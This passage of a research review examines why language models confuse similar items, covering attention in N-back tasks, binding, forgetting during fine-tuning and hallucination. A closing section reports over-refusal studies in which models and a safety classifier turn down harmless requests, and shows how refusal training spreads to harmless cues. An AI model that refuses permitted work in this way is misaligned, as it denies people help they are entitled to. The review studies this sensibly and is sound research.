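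The 15 models came from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, had up to 14 billion parameters and dated from 2024 or earlier. Each series had 24 letters. The prompt showed the correct answers for all previous letters, so a model's earlier mistakes could not affect its later answers. Median sensitivity fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back.

When the models missed a true match, their most important attention heads usually attended to the right letter. In about half of these misses, the heads' output already pointed to the wrong answer. In about a third, it pointed to the right answer, which the models then lost in later layers.

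Gong then changed the models' internal activity in several ways. Two of the 45 combinations of model and distance performed too close to chance to be useful, which left 43.

| Change | Median effect on d′ |
|---|---|
| Remove half of the other letters' identity | +0.60 |
| Sharpen the attention of the three main heads | +0.05 |
| Remove equally many random dimensions | −0.03 |
| Remove the identity of the right letter | −1.54 |

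Removing half of the competitors' identity improved sensitivity in 42 of the 43 cases, and it helped larger models more. At 3-back, the sensitivity of the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, rose from 1.60 to 3.38. The random removal had almost no effect, so the improvement did not come from disturbing the model in general. The method is not a practical remedy, because the experimenter has to know the right letter to leave it intact.

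A simple formula explains why removal should help more than sharpening:

d′ = (s + (1 − α)b) / √((1 − α)²D² + Z²)

Here s is the difference that a true match makes to the model's decision, b is the bias that competitors add, D is the random variation they cause, and Z is all other random variation. The experimenter removes a fraction α of the competitors' content. Lures push non-matches towards "match", which makes b negative. If s = 2, b = −0.5 and D = Z = 1, sensitivity is 1.5/√2 = 1.06. Removing half of the competitors' content raises it to 1.75/√1.25 = 1.57. Sharpening one head removes only the small amount of unwanted content that head was adding, while other heads keep adding theirs. The formula does not explain why removing all of the competitors' content worked less well than removing half, with a median gain of 0.46.

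Attention did go wrong when the models accepted a lure. In 91–96% of these cases, a neighbouring line received more attention than the right one. Gong explains that the heads search for the current letter, which on these trials is at the lure's position. The models still had the information they needed to reject the lure. At 2-back, a probe correctly identified 95% of the accepted lures. On Gong's explanation, the models err by treating the letter the head found as a match without checking its position.

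This explanation is reasonable, but it means that lure errors start as retrieval competition, where the model attends to an item because it resembles the current one. The removal experiment does not fully separate the two accounts either. Gong weakened the identity of the competing letters in every layer, which may also have reduced attention to the lures. The improvement came almost entirely from fewer false alarms. The hit rate barely changed, so the intervention did little for missed matches, which are the best evidence that models misread a letter after finding it.

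The attention-precision account still has some support in very small models. The transformers Gong trained with a single attention layer got worse as N grew. Adding a second layer and a residual stream removed the decline, because the model could first copy the earlier letter to the current position and then compare the two. Even in the single-layer models, how sharply attention separated neighbouring positions did not predict how often the models accepted lures. The N-back results suggest predicting errors by measuring how strongly competitors affect the decision, as well as where the model attends.

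### Three ways to retrieve a partner

Many prompts require a model to remember which items belong together, which researchers call binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studies how models do this in short texts. One text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the model is asked what Tim loves. Earlier work suggested that a model finds the position of Tim's clause, the fourth, and then retrieves the food or drink there. *Mixing Mechanisms* calls this the positional mechanism and reports two more.

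The lexical mechanism finds the clause that contains "Tim" and retrieves the other item in it. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to "tea". The pointer is useful when the answer comes first in its clause. The answer to "Who loves tea?" is "Tim", but the model's vector at "Tim" cannot contain anything about "tea", because "tea" comes later. The model therefore first has to compute a pointer to "Tim" from the vector at "tea".

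Normally, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the model a second text, in which Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and asked what Ann loves. They took the vector at the last token of this question, just before the model retrieved the answer, and put it in place of the corresponding vector for the original text. Each mechanism then predicts a different answer:

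| Mechanism | What the new vector refers to | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | Jam |
| Lexical | Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | Pie | Pie |

All nine models tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters, showed the same general pattern. With 20 clauses, the positional mechanism mostly determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it explained only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from nearby clauses.

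This happens because the positional signal spreads out in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe it as a bell curve centred on the correct clause, whose width depends on position. Suppose the curve has a standard deviation of half a clause near the beginning and three clauses in the middle (invented numbers). The neighbouring clause then gets 14% as much support as the correct one near the beginning, but 95% as much in the middle. The lexical and reflexive signals each support a single clause, so they can correct the positional signal when they are strong enough.

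A formula that added the three signals predicted Gemma-2-2B's answers with an average agreement of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula with only a precise positional signal scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating all clauses as equally likely. Replacing the bell curve in the full formula with a single point reduced agreement to 0.85, so the blur towards neighbouring clauses is part of the model's behaviour.

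Longer texts weaken the correction. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put unrelated sentences between the clauses, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of added text, the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first clause. This could help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long documents.

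These experiments altered the models' activity to make the mechanisms disagree, so they do not show how often each one causes an ordinary error. But they suggest that when a model answers with Pete's drink when asked for Joe's, the reason may be that the two clauses are next to each other, even if the names and drinks have nothing in common. If the model represents neighbouring positions alike, this could also be called an effect of similarity, but a developer who compared only the vectors for the names would not detect it.

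### Binding colours and shapes

Models that process pictures face the same problem. A picture of a red square and a blue circle has the same colours and shapes as one of a blue square and a red circle. If a model represented each picture by adding up the vectors for "red", "square", "blue" and "circle", both pictures would have the same representation, and no readout could tell them apart.

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell et al., 2024) uses this problem to explain the failures of models that combine vision and language. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reviews this and other work and reports that, in pictures with several objects, such models become noticeably less accurate when the objects are crowded together or share features. If similarity causes interference, shared features should have this effect. Crowding is a separate cause, so an experiment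 would have to keep it constant to measure the effect of similarity alone.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that these models track objects by assigning each one an index based on its location. Like the positional mechanism for text, the index does not depend on the object's colour or shape. They traced binding errors directly to failures of this indexing, so here too, models could confuse objects because of where they are as well as what they look like.

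*Formalizing the Binding Problem* proposes using probes to measure how much information a representation contains about which features belong together, and applies the method to vision transformers. This could help distinguish overlap in storage from errors in retrieval. If the information is missing, the objects were already mixed up in storage, but if a probe can recover it and the model still answers wrongly, the error is in retrieval, as seems to be the case for many of the letters in Gong's experiments.

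### How much depends on similarity?

These studies are strong evidence that items in a prompt can interfere with each other, and they support the predictions that errors come from competitors and become more common as competitors are added. But most of them varied the number or position of competitors rather than their similarity. The update lists added more values, the fan experiment added more facts, and the N-back lures were always identical to the current letter. None of these results show whether a competitor with a cosine similarity of 0.8 causes more errors than one with a similarity of 0.4, so they provide much less evidence about the prediction that errors rise with measured similarity.

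Cao and colleagues adapted a test of false memory in people for GPT-4.1. They gave the model lists of related words, then tested whether it would recognise a word that linked them but was not on the list. It wrongly recognised 11.4% of these linking words, compared with 5.3% of other words that were not on the list. Two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, rejected every linking word. The effect in GPT-4.1 is in the expected direction but much weaker than in people.

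*Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2024) tested confusion between members of the same category. The researchers gave models a list of about half the members of a category, such as birds, and asked whether a particular bird was on the list. People had already rated how typical each bird was. Typical birds have more in common with the rest of their category, so a missing robin should be easier to confuse with the listed birds than a missing penguin. In Mistral and SOLAR, two open models, the probability of correctly answering "absent" was lower for more typical items in many of the categories. The effect did not appear for items that were on the list, where the model could find the word in the prompt. Llama 2, Llama 3 and two older models showed no significant effect for missing items.

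This fits the hypothesis that similar competitors make errors more likely, at least when the right answer is that something is missing. But the scale came from human ratings, and typical birds are also more common in text, so frequency could explain some of the result.

Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, measured whether a model's internal vectors for two tokens had moved closer together or further apart after the model learned to associate them. They chose token pairs from 17 narrow bands of cosine similarity between 0.1 and 0.95, and repeated each pair many times in a prompt until the model could predict the second token from the first. They tested six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with between 1 and 9 billion parameters.

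After the models learned the pairs, pairs that had started with a similarity below about 0.5 were closer together. Pairs that had started between 0.55 and 0.75 had moved apart, and pairs above 0.75 had changed little on average. Some theories of human memory predict this pattern, in which moderately similar memories separate while very similar ones do not.

Kolling and colleagues also measured how much the second token's vector resembled those of 1,000 other tokens that might have followed the first. Very similar pairs moved apart when this resemblance was moderate or high, but stayed about as close as before when it was low. The average for very similar pairs hid this difference. The effect of similarity within a pair therefore depends on these other tokens, so a developer who measured only that similarity could miss the effect.

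The experiment does not show that intermediate similarity causes more confusion. The models reached 90–100% accuracy, and the analysis covered how the vectors moved, not which pairs produced errors. Each pair of tokens was a cue and its answer, not two competing answers to the same cue. The vectors also came from the last layer, where they largely reflect the token the model is about to predict, so some of the separation may only mean that the model had learned to predict different tokens at the two positions.

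Two items may have a cosine similarity of 0.65 when they first appear in a prompt and a lower one by the time the model has to tell them apart. If this separation prevents errors, similarity measured early will exaggerate the risk more for moderately similar items than for very similar ones. A straight line would then fit the relationship between similarity and error rate badly, even if interference caused the errors.

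## Confusing entities and facts learned in training

A model can also confuse facts that are not in the prompt. It stores these facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many facts share the same weights, so teaching a model something new may change its answers about something else. Kaplan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that similarity predicts such errors. They measured how similarly a model represented old and new names before they taught it the new ones.

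### New facts that displace old ones

Kaplan and colleagues began by asking Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, about real facts, such as the capital of France. They asked about each fact with 20 different sets of worked examples in the prompt, and kept the facts that the model always got right and those it never got right. Then they fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on other facts that it had always got right.

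Accuracy on these test facts first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training included only facts the model already knew, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the drop came from learning new facts, not from fine-tuning itself. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, lost 11–12 points.

This could have several causes. Fine-tuning might teach the model to answer whether or not it has learned the answer, in which case all new facts should do similar harm. The model might run out of capacity to store facts, in which case the harm should depend on the number of new facts. Or new facts might interfere with similar old ones, in which case the harm should depend on which names appear in the new facts.

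Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a random country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every new fact, even when there were a million of them. Learning a million places with names built from real ones lowered accuracy on old facts by 39 points, but places with random identifiers lowered it by only 0–4 points at any scale. Lack of room cannot easily explain this difference, because the number of new facts was the same. A general habit of answering cannot easily explain it either. Replacing the countries with invented names or random codes made almost no difference.

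They then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like name with pieces of identifiers. The model learned 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

| New names | Mean cosine with real cities before training | Accuracy lost on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
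| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A probe trained to recognise cities ranked the names in the same order. It gave real cities an average probability of 91%, name-like names 71% and identifiers 29%. In two smaller repeats, the cosine ranking held both times, but the probe's ranking held only once.

### How overlap leads to forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues explain the ranking with a simple model of memory. Each place x has a key k_x, which is the model's vector for its name, and each answer y has a direction u_y. The memory is a matrix W, which is the sum of one product for every stored fact:

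W = Σ u_answer k_xᵀ

To answer a question about place x, the model gives each possible answer a score and chooses the highest:

score of y for x = u_yᵀ W k_x

If all the keys were at right angles, each would retrieve only its own answer, but when they overlap, each also retrieves a little of the others' answers.

Suppose that the model now learns that a new place j is in country a. One training step changes the memory by:

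ΔW = η (u_a − ū) k_jᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, and ū is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the probability that the model currently gives each answer. The step strengthens the right answer and weakens whatever the model expected instead. For an old place h, the score of answer y changes by:

η × u_y · (u_a − ū) × (k_j · k_h)

The last factor is the overlap of the two keys, which equals their cosine similarity if both have length 1. It is the only part of the formula that depends on the old place.

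For example, suppose a model scores Italy 1 point above Greece as the country Milan is in. The model then learns that Bergadena is in Greece, which raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 0.5 and lowers Italy's by 0.5. If the keys for Milan and Bergadena have a cosine similarity of 0.8, Greece's score for Milan rises by 0.4 and Italy's falls by 0.4, so Italy's lead shrinks to 0.2. A second fact like this would make the model put Milan in Greece. With a similarity of 0.1, the first fact would shrink the lead only to 0.9.

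When there are many new facts, they push the old answer towards different countries and partly cancel out. The typical size of the total push grows with the square root of S, the sum of the squared overlaps. A hundred new names with an overlap of 0.8 give S = 64, and a hundred with an overlap of 0.1 give S = 1, so the first set pushes eight times as hard. The chance of forgetting an old fact is then roughly:

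g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

The margin m is the old answer's lead over the next-best answer, d is the number of dimensions, and g is a decreasing function. Forgetting should therefore increase with accumulated overlap and decrease with the margin.

The results partly support the role of the margin. Accuracy fell by about 21 points on facts the model had known less reliably, compared with 13 on well-known facts. But on facts it had barely known, accuracy fell from about 16% to 4–5% when the model trained only on facts it already knew, and only to about 14% when training also included new facts. The formula instead predicts that new facts do more harm.

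### The order, but not the size

When name-like names replace identifiers, cosine similarity rises by a factor of 1.6 and forgetting by a factor of 4.9. The formula is consistent with this difference because it doesn't specify g, but for the same reason it predicts only which names will cause more forgetting, not how much more. Kaplan and colleagues call their account qualitative.

If we assume that g follows the tail of a normal curve and that all old facts have the same margin, we can fit the curve to the 2.1 points lost with identifiers. The fitted curve predicts losses of 5.7, 7.6 and 9.9 points for the other names, fairly close to the actual 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3. For a million name-like names, it predicts a loss of 45 points, and the actual loss was 39. For a million identifiers, it predicts a loss of 42 points, but the actual loss was at most 4.

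No other choice of g would solve this problem. With the cosines in the table, S is about 200,000 for a million identifiers and about 5,000 for 10,000 name-like names. The formula therefore predicts that the identifiers do more harm than the names, but they did less. So when the number of facts varies as well as the kind of name, the formula gets even the order wrong.

The cosine measure is probably the cause. A similarity of 0.45 between random codes and cities suggests that all the vectors share a large component, which centring would remove. If the centred similarity of the identifiers were close to zero, a million of them could still have a small S. Without centred values, a developer could use these results to rank training sets of equal size by the similarity of their names, but not to compare a small set of similar names with a large set of dissimilar ones.

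The derivation also assumes that every new fact has a different answer, but in the experiment each country was the answer for thousands of the invented places. And it assumes that the keys stay fixed during training, but the vectors for old places moved.

### Protecting old facts

Kaplan and colleagues reduced forgetting with self-distillation, in which a model learns partly from an earlier copy of itself. They first trained the model briefly on known facts and froze a copy. They then trained the model to give the right answers while keeping its probabilities for possible answers close to the copy's. On real facts, this reduced forgetting from about 15 points to about 2. The model still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% in ordinary training.

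In the experiment with 10,000 name-like places, the penalty worked almost as well when it covered only the copy's 76 most likely tokens at each position as when it covered every token. Covering 76 random tokens did nothing. This fits the theory, because an old fact is lost when a competing answer overtakes it, and the most likely tokens include the strongest competitors.

Limiting changes to the weights was much less effective. A penalty that kept the weights close to their earlier values left forgetting near 10 points in the same experiment. On real facts, the model kept 91% of the old facts with self-distillation and at most 83% with any method that restricted the weights. According to the theory, this is because a limit on the total change protects all old facts equally, while interference mainly affects those that overlap with new facts.

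A developer who only wants to change how a model responds can use a simpler method and update only the attention layers. When Kaplan and colleagues did this, the model learned 1% of the new facts and kept 93% of the old ones. They also tested this method and self-distillation on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and responses. Accuracy on old facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard training, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. The test had only 229 questions, so the difference between self-distillation and attention-only training is about two questions.

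### Spelling or representation?

The main weakness of the experiment is that the names differed in spelling as well as in representation. Each step from "Bergadena" to a random identifier replaced tokens found in real place names with tokens that don't appear in them. Learning about Bergadena might change how the model processes "Berg", and so damage its knowledge of Bergamo, regardless of how similar its representations of the two full names are.

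Kaplan and colleagues compared the model's internal vectors for old places before and after training, measuring drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity. Drift reached about 11% with name-like names, but only 5% with identifiers and about 5% when the model learned the name-like names with self-distillation. The additional drift therefore appeared in the same condition as the additional forgetting. But changes in how the model processes shared tokens could also cause drift, so this result does not rule out spelling as the cause.

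The representations of the old places also moved away from those of the new ones, and the cosine similarity between them fell by about 0.09. Kolling and colleagues' moderately similar tokens moved apart in much the same way within a prompt. Some old facts may have been lost because their keys moved, rather than because new answers leaked into them as the formula describes.

Self-distillation prevented most of the forgetting without changing the spelling of the names or their initial similarity. This shows that neither kind of overlap has to cause forgetting, but not which kind caused it in ordinary training. The failure of the weight penalty suggests that forgetting isn't just a result of changing the weights too much. But it doesn't show which kind of overlap was responsible either, because new facts could interfere with old ones along specific directions whether the overlap came from shared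 tokens or shared meaning.

A better test would use names that share tokens with cities but that the model represents as something else, or city names in another script that share no tokens with the old ones. The experiment also compared only four group averages, so it doesn't show that Milan is more at risk than Oslo if the new names are closer to Milan. The interference hypothesis also requires the wrong answers to come from similar new places, but the experiment measured only how many old facts the model lost.

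### Frequent facts that hide rare ones

A model may also replace a rare fact with a more frequent one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, call this knowledge overshadowing. In one of their examples, a model that has seen "Happy New Year" far more often than "Happy Groundhog Day" may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year", as though "Groundhog" were missing.

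They measured this by dividing the rate at which the model gives the frequent answer to the rare prompt by the rate at which it gives that answer to the frequent prompt. If it completes "Happy New" with "Year" 90% of the time and "Happy Groundhog" with "Year" 45% of the time, the relative error rate R is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues trained models on artificial data in which the frequent statement was 2 to 100 times as common as the rare one, and found that:

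R = α log(P / P_c)

P is how many times more common the frequent statement is than the rare one, and α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of P adds the same amount to the error rate R, which rose in the same way with model size, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. R also rose with the relative length L, which is the length of the prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rare statement. A seven-token prompt with one distinguishing token has an L of 7.

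Zhang and colleagues then used the law to predict the error rates of models that they fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary language. The average error was 8.0% of the true rate, so a prediction would typically miss a true rate of 50% by 4 percentage points. This is much more precise than the prediction from overlap. However, it requires knowing how often each fact appears in the training data, which outsiders don't know for the leading commercial models. For those models, the study offers only individual examples. GPT-4o, for instance, gave a cat in Schrödinger's box a 50% chance of being alive, although a long description of the box had mentioned that the cat was already dead.

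Frequency cannot explain why name-like places did more harm than identifiers in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, because the model learned the same number of facts about each. Overshadowing is also related to similarity. A high L means that two prompts share most of their tokens, so the law already includes a rough measure of cue similarity. Perhaps similarity determines which facts compete and frequency determines which one the model produces.

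The study's remedy also depends on the distinguishing word. It compares the model's probability for each answer with and without that word, and favours answers that the word makes more likely. This raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small 2023 model, from 22% to 50% on a set of synthetic facts.

### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

A model that gives a wrong answer may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. Competition at retrieval can only affect stored facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) separates these cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. It counts a fact as stored if the model can supply it after reading the original text up to where the fact appears. It counts the fact as known if the model can also answer four questions about it without that text, two of which ask for the fact in reverse.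 A model fails a reverse question if, for example, it can say where Oasis played their first show but can't name the band that played its first show at that club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both from 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without written reasoning. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, and far fewer of the facts they had not stored.

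Rare facts were particularly hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited, but it could directly recall only 63% of the stored rare facts, compared with 85% of the popular ones. In the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters reduced the share of facts that were neither stored nor known from 85% to 23%, but recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

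These failures can occur without interference, though they resemble it. In ACT-R, too, a rarely used fact is hard to retrieve even when no other facts compete with it. The original text also provides many extra cues, which would aid recall with or without competition. Calderon and colleagues graded answers as right or wrong without checking whether the wrong ones came from similar facts. A test of whether similarity matters could use their method to select stored facts, then check whether those with more similar competitors are harder to recall.

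### Errors that disappear with new wording

Another way to check whether a model has access to a fact is to reword the question. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, studied confident wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, two small models from 2024 and 2025. They varied the wording, the instructions and the way the model samples its answers, without adding hints. They called an error a semantic illusion if any variation produced the right answer, and a confabulation if none did.

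With about ten rewordings, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. In the remaining 2%, the model never gave the right answer but sometimes expressed uncertainty. When one of the instructions allowed the model to say it didn't know, confabulations fell to 4%, and most of the former confabulations became expressions of uncertainty.

The 62% figure may exaggerate how much the models knew, because a single right answer was enough to count as knowing the fact. On a typical question in this group, Gemma answered only 17% of the rewordings correctly and Llama 13%, and some of those right answers could have been lucky guesses. The figure could also be too low, because some errors classed as confabulations might be reclassified as semantic illusions if the researchers tried more rewordings.

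Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the result above. They compared average performance on two styles of question, and that average stays the same if rewording corrects some answers and makes an equal number of correct ones wrong. Their questions also had fewer variations, and many of their models were much larger.

If a model's answer depends on how a question is worded, some wordings may be cueing the wrong fact. To support interference as the explanation, a study would have to show that the successful wordings make the model's internal representation of the question less similar to those of competing facts. A confabulation may instead occur because the model never learned the fact.

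Limited memory could cause confident errors even if similarity had no effect. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) consider a model that has to judge whether arbitrary items, such as book numbers, are real. If real items are a tiny fraction of all plausible ones, a model that accepts every real item and a share ε of the false ones needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per real item. Accepting 1% of false items takes about 6.6 bits per real item, and accepting 0.1% takes about 10. They prove that, with too little memory, the best strategy under a standard training objective is to be confident about all real items and equally confident about some false ones.

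The theory treats all items as interchangeable, so it gives a false item the same chance of being accepted as real whether or not it resembles a real one. Small transformers trained on random strings and language models fine-tuned on real book numbers both behaved as the theory predicts. The theory is compatible with the earlier experiment, in which identifiers were harmless, because Kaplan and colleagues tested whether new identifiers displaced old facts, not whether the model would accept identifiers it had never seen.

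### Familiar names and false confidence

A model may also answer wrongly because it recognises a name but hasn't learned the fact in question. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. By default, the model declines to answer questions about people and things. When it recognises a name, features for familiar entities switch off this default and it answers. It may then invent an answer if it hasn't learned the real one, for example when it recognises a researcher's name but hasn't learned which papers they wrote.

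Ferrando, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, another small model from 2024. Changing these features could make the model refuse to answer questions about familiar athletes or films, or invent details about unfamiliar ones. Recognising an entity does not guarantee a correct answer. In a small follow-up, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when asked in Arabic, and the features could still control whether it answered.

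An unfamiliar name that resembles a famous one might trigger these features by mistake. Similarity to known names would then predict that the model answers when it should decline. It would not necessarily predict what the model says, because the model might invent details instead of borrowing them from the famous person. A test should therefore count invented answers separately from answers that are true of the famous person. The steering experiments show that recognition affects whether the model answers, but they do not show that resemblance to a famous name is enough to cause false recognition.

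### People and organisations with similar names

Confusing two real people or companies can do serious harm. A Munich court found that Google's AI-generated search summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, according to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026). Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, blames "entity conflation", in which a system combines true facts about different entities into a false statement about one of them. In the United States, the author James Keene is suing Google over summaries that allegedly described Keene as serving a life sentence for murder. Keene's claims are unproven, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

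Neither case shows that similar names or similar representations caused the errors. The search summaries also draw on web pages, so a system could have confused items in its prompt, facts from its training, or both.

Some direct evidence comes from historical records. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested whether models could tell if two mentions of a name in sources about the Mongol world referred to the same person. In five pairs, the names belonged to different people but were identical once the spelling was standardised. Given only the names, five models got all five pairs wrong. They also got all seven pairs wrong in a set of nearly identical names.

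For identical names, this failure provides little evidence about interference, because nothing in the names distinguishes the two people. Dates, family ties and political setting can be used to tell them apart. When the models received such evidence from the sources, they got 88–100% right on 98 pairs of names written in different languages. A developer who wants to test for interference should therefore give the model enough information to distinguish the people, then check whether it still confuses people whose representations are similar.

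In *Beyond coauthorship*, the study of transport research, two Claude models judged whether pairs of researchers with the same surname and first initial were the same person. The models were given the researchers' full names, typical journals, three paper titles and the surnames of shared coauthors. They agreed on only 42% of 372 pairs. A manual check of seven proposed matches confirmed six, but the other had merged two different people, Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim. Their several shared coauthors evidently outweighed the difference in their given names. A measure that compared only the names would have missed this source of similarity.

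## Refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones

A model can also mistake a harmless request for a harmful one and refuse it. Researchers call this over-refusal. They test for it with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

### How common over-refusal is now

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Jordan ran several of these tests on six models. XSTest is an older set of 250 requests, while OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject are newer and harder. Jordan counted a reply as a refusal only if two AI judges from other companies agreed that it was one.

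| Share of harmless requests refused | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |

Unlike the newer tests, XSTest is close to solved. The table also leaves out requests that Anthropic's separate classifier blocked before or while Opus 5 answered. The classifier blocked another 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard, almost three times as many requests as Opus 5 itself refused. Similarity between vectors inside Opus 5 may not predict what the classifier blocks, so tests of the interference hypothesis should count the model's refusals and the classifier's blocks separately.

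These tests use requests chosen to provoke mistakes. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), three open-weight models refused only 2.3–4.3% of 100,000 real user prompts, and some of those refusals may have been correct. Wrongful refusals can be far more common in particular fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 was given 12 harmless biology prompts five times each and refused 92% of the time. Mistral Large 3 refused less than 1% of all the biology prompts, including the riskier ones.

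Newer models refuse somewhat fewer harmless requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model makes fewer unnecessary refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 would still block some harmless uses, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch.

Refusals seem to depend mostly on the request, not on chance. When Jordan repeated refused requests four times, between 2% and 15% of them, depending on the model, got a mixture of refusals and answers. This share rises to as much as a third under other ways of handling replies on which the judges disagreed. Even so, most refusals are consistent enough that some property of the request might predict them.

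### How training ties refusal to harmless details

Developers often teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. These examples don't identify which part of the request is the reason for refusing. Xue and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help with a testimonial video in which actors will pose as genuine customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training can also tie refusal to the phrase "Can you help me", the plan to make a video and the wish to promote a product. Xue and colleagues call such harmless cues refusal triggers.

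To isolate these triggers, they wrote harmless versions of about 250 training requests, including the filing cabinet question. They kept a version only if GPT-4o answered it. The further rewordings had three levels. Level 1 keeps every object and action but may use different words, level 2 may drop one detail, and level 3 may drop any number. At level 3, the question about getting documents from a filing cabinet became one about how to "safely obtain documents from an office environment".

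The researchers tested the Llama 3 model described earlier, which someone had modified to refuse very little, and the 2023 chat version of Llama 2, which already had some safety training. They trained both on a mixture of refusals, weighted 0.2, and helpful answers, weighted 0.8.

| Harmless requests refused | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
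| Original triggers | 4% | 71% | 22% | 67% |
| Level 1 | 3% | 71% | 17% | 66% |
| Level 2 | 3% | 64% | 15% | 62% |
| Level 3 | 2% | 45% | 3% | 32% |

Refusals fell as the requests moved further from the harmful originals, as the interference hypothesis predicts. But in Llama 2, part of this pattern existed before the training, when the model refused 22% of the original triggers and 3% of the loosest rewordings. The training raised the refusal rate by 45 percentage points for the original triggers and 29 for the loosest rewordings. In Llama 3, the corresponding increases were 68 and 43 points.

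How far refusal spreads also depends on the helpful answers in the training mixture. When Llama 3 was trained on refusals alone, it refused 96% of even the loosest rewordings, so distance from the triggers made almost no difference.

### Trigger-matched training data

If a model has learned to associate harmless details with refusal, a developer can train it to answer requests that contain them. Xue and colleagues compared two sets of helpful examples. One was Alpaca, with about 22,000 ordinary instructions, and the other had only 248 examples, all made from the refusal triggers. The table shows the results for Llama 3. Koala contains ordinary chatbot requests, and SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI contain harmful ones.

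| | Before safety training | With Alpaca | With trigger-matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses Koala | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Refuses OR-Bench's hard set | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Refuses school maths problems | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Complies with SORRY-Bench | 86% | 1% | 8% |
| Complies with HEx-PHI | 85% | 0% | 2% |

The small set of matched examples prevented far more over-refusal than the large general set, but it led to somewhat more compliance with harmful requests. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the level before safety training. For Llama 3, this happened only on Koala, where refusals fell from 5.0% to 4.4%, and only with a different training method, reinforcement learning. The increase in harmful compliance was also larger with that method. Llama 3 complied with 25% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, compared with 8% when the helpful examples came from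 Alpaca.

The matched examples had to be very close to the triggers. With level 2 rewordings as the helpful examples instead, Llama 3 refused 55% of Koala requests, almost as many as with Alpaca, and with level 3 rewordings it refused 60%. Refusal had spread easily to rewordings at both levels, but in this experiment permission to answer hardly carried over to loosely related requests.

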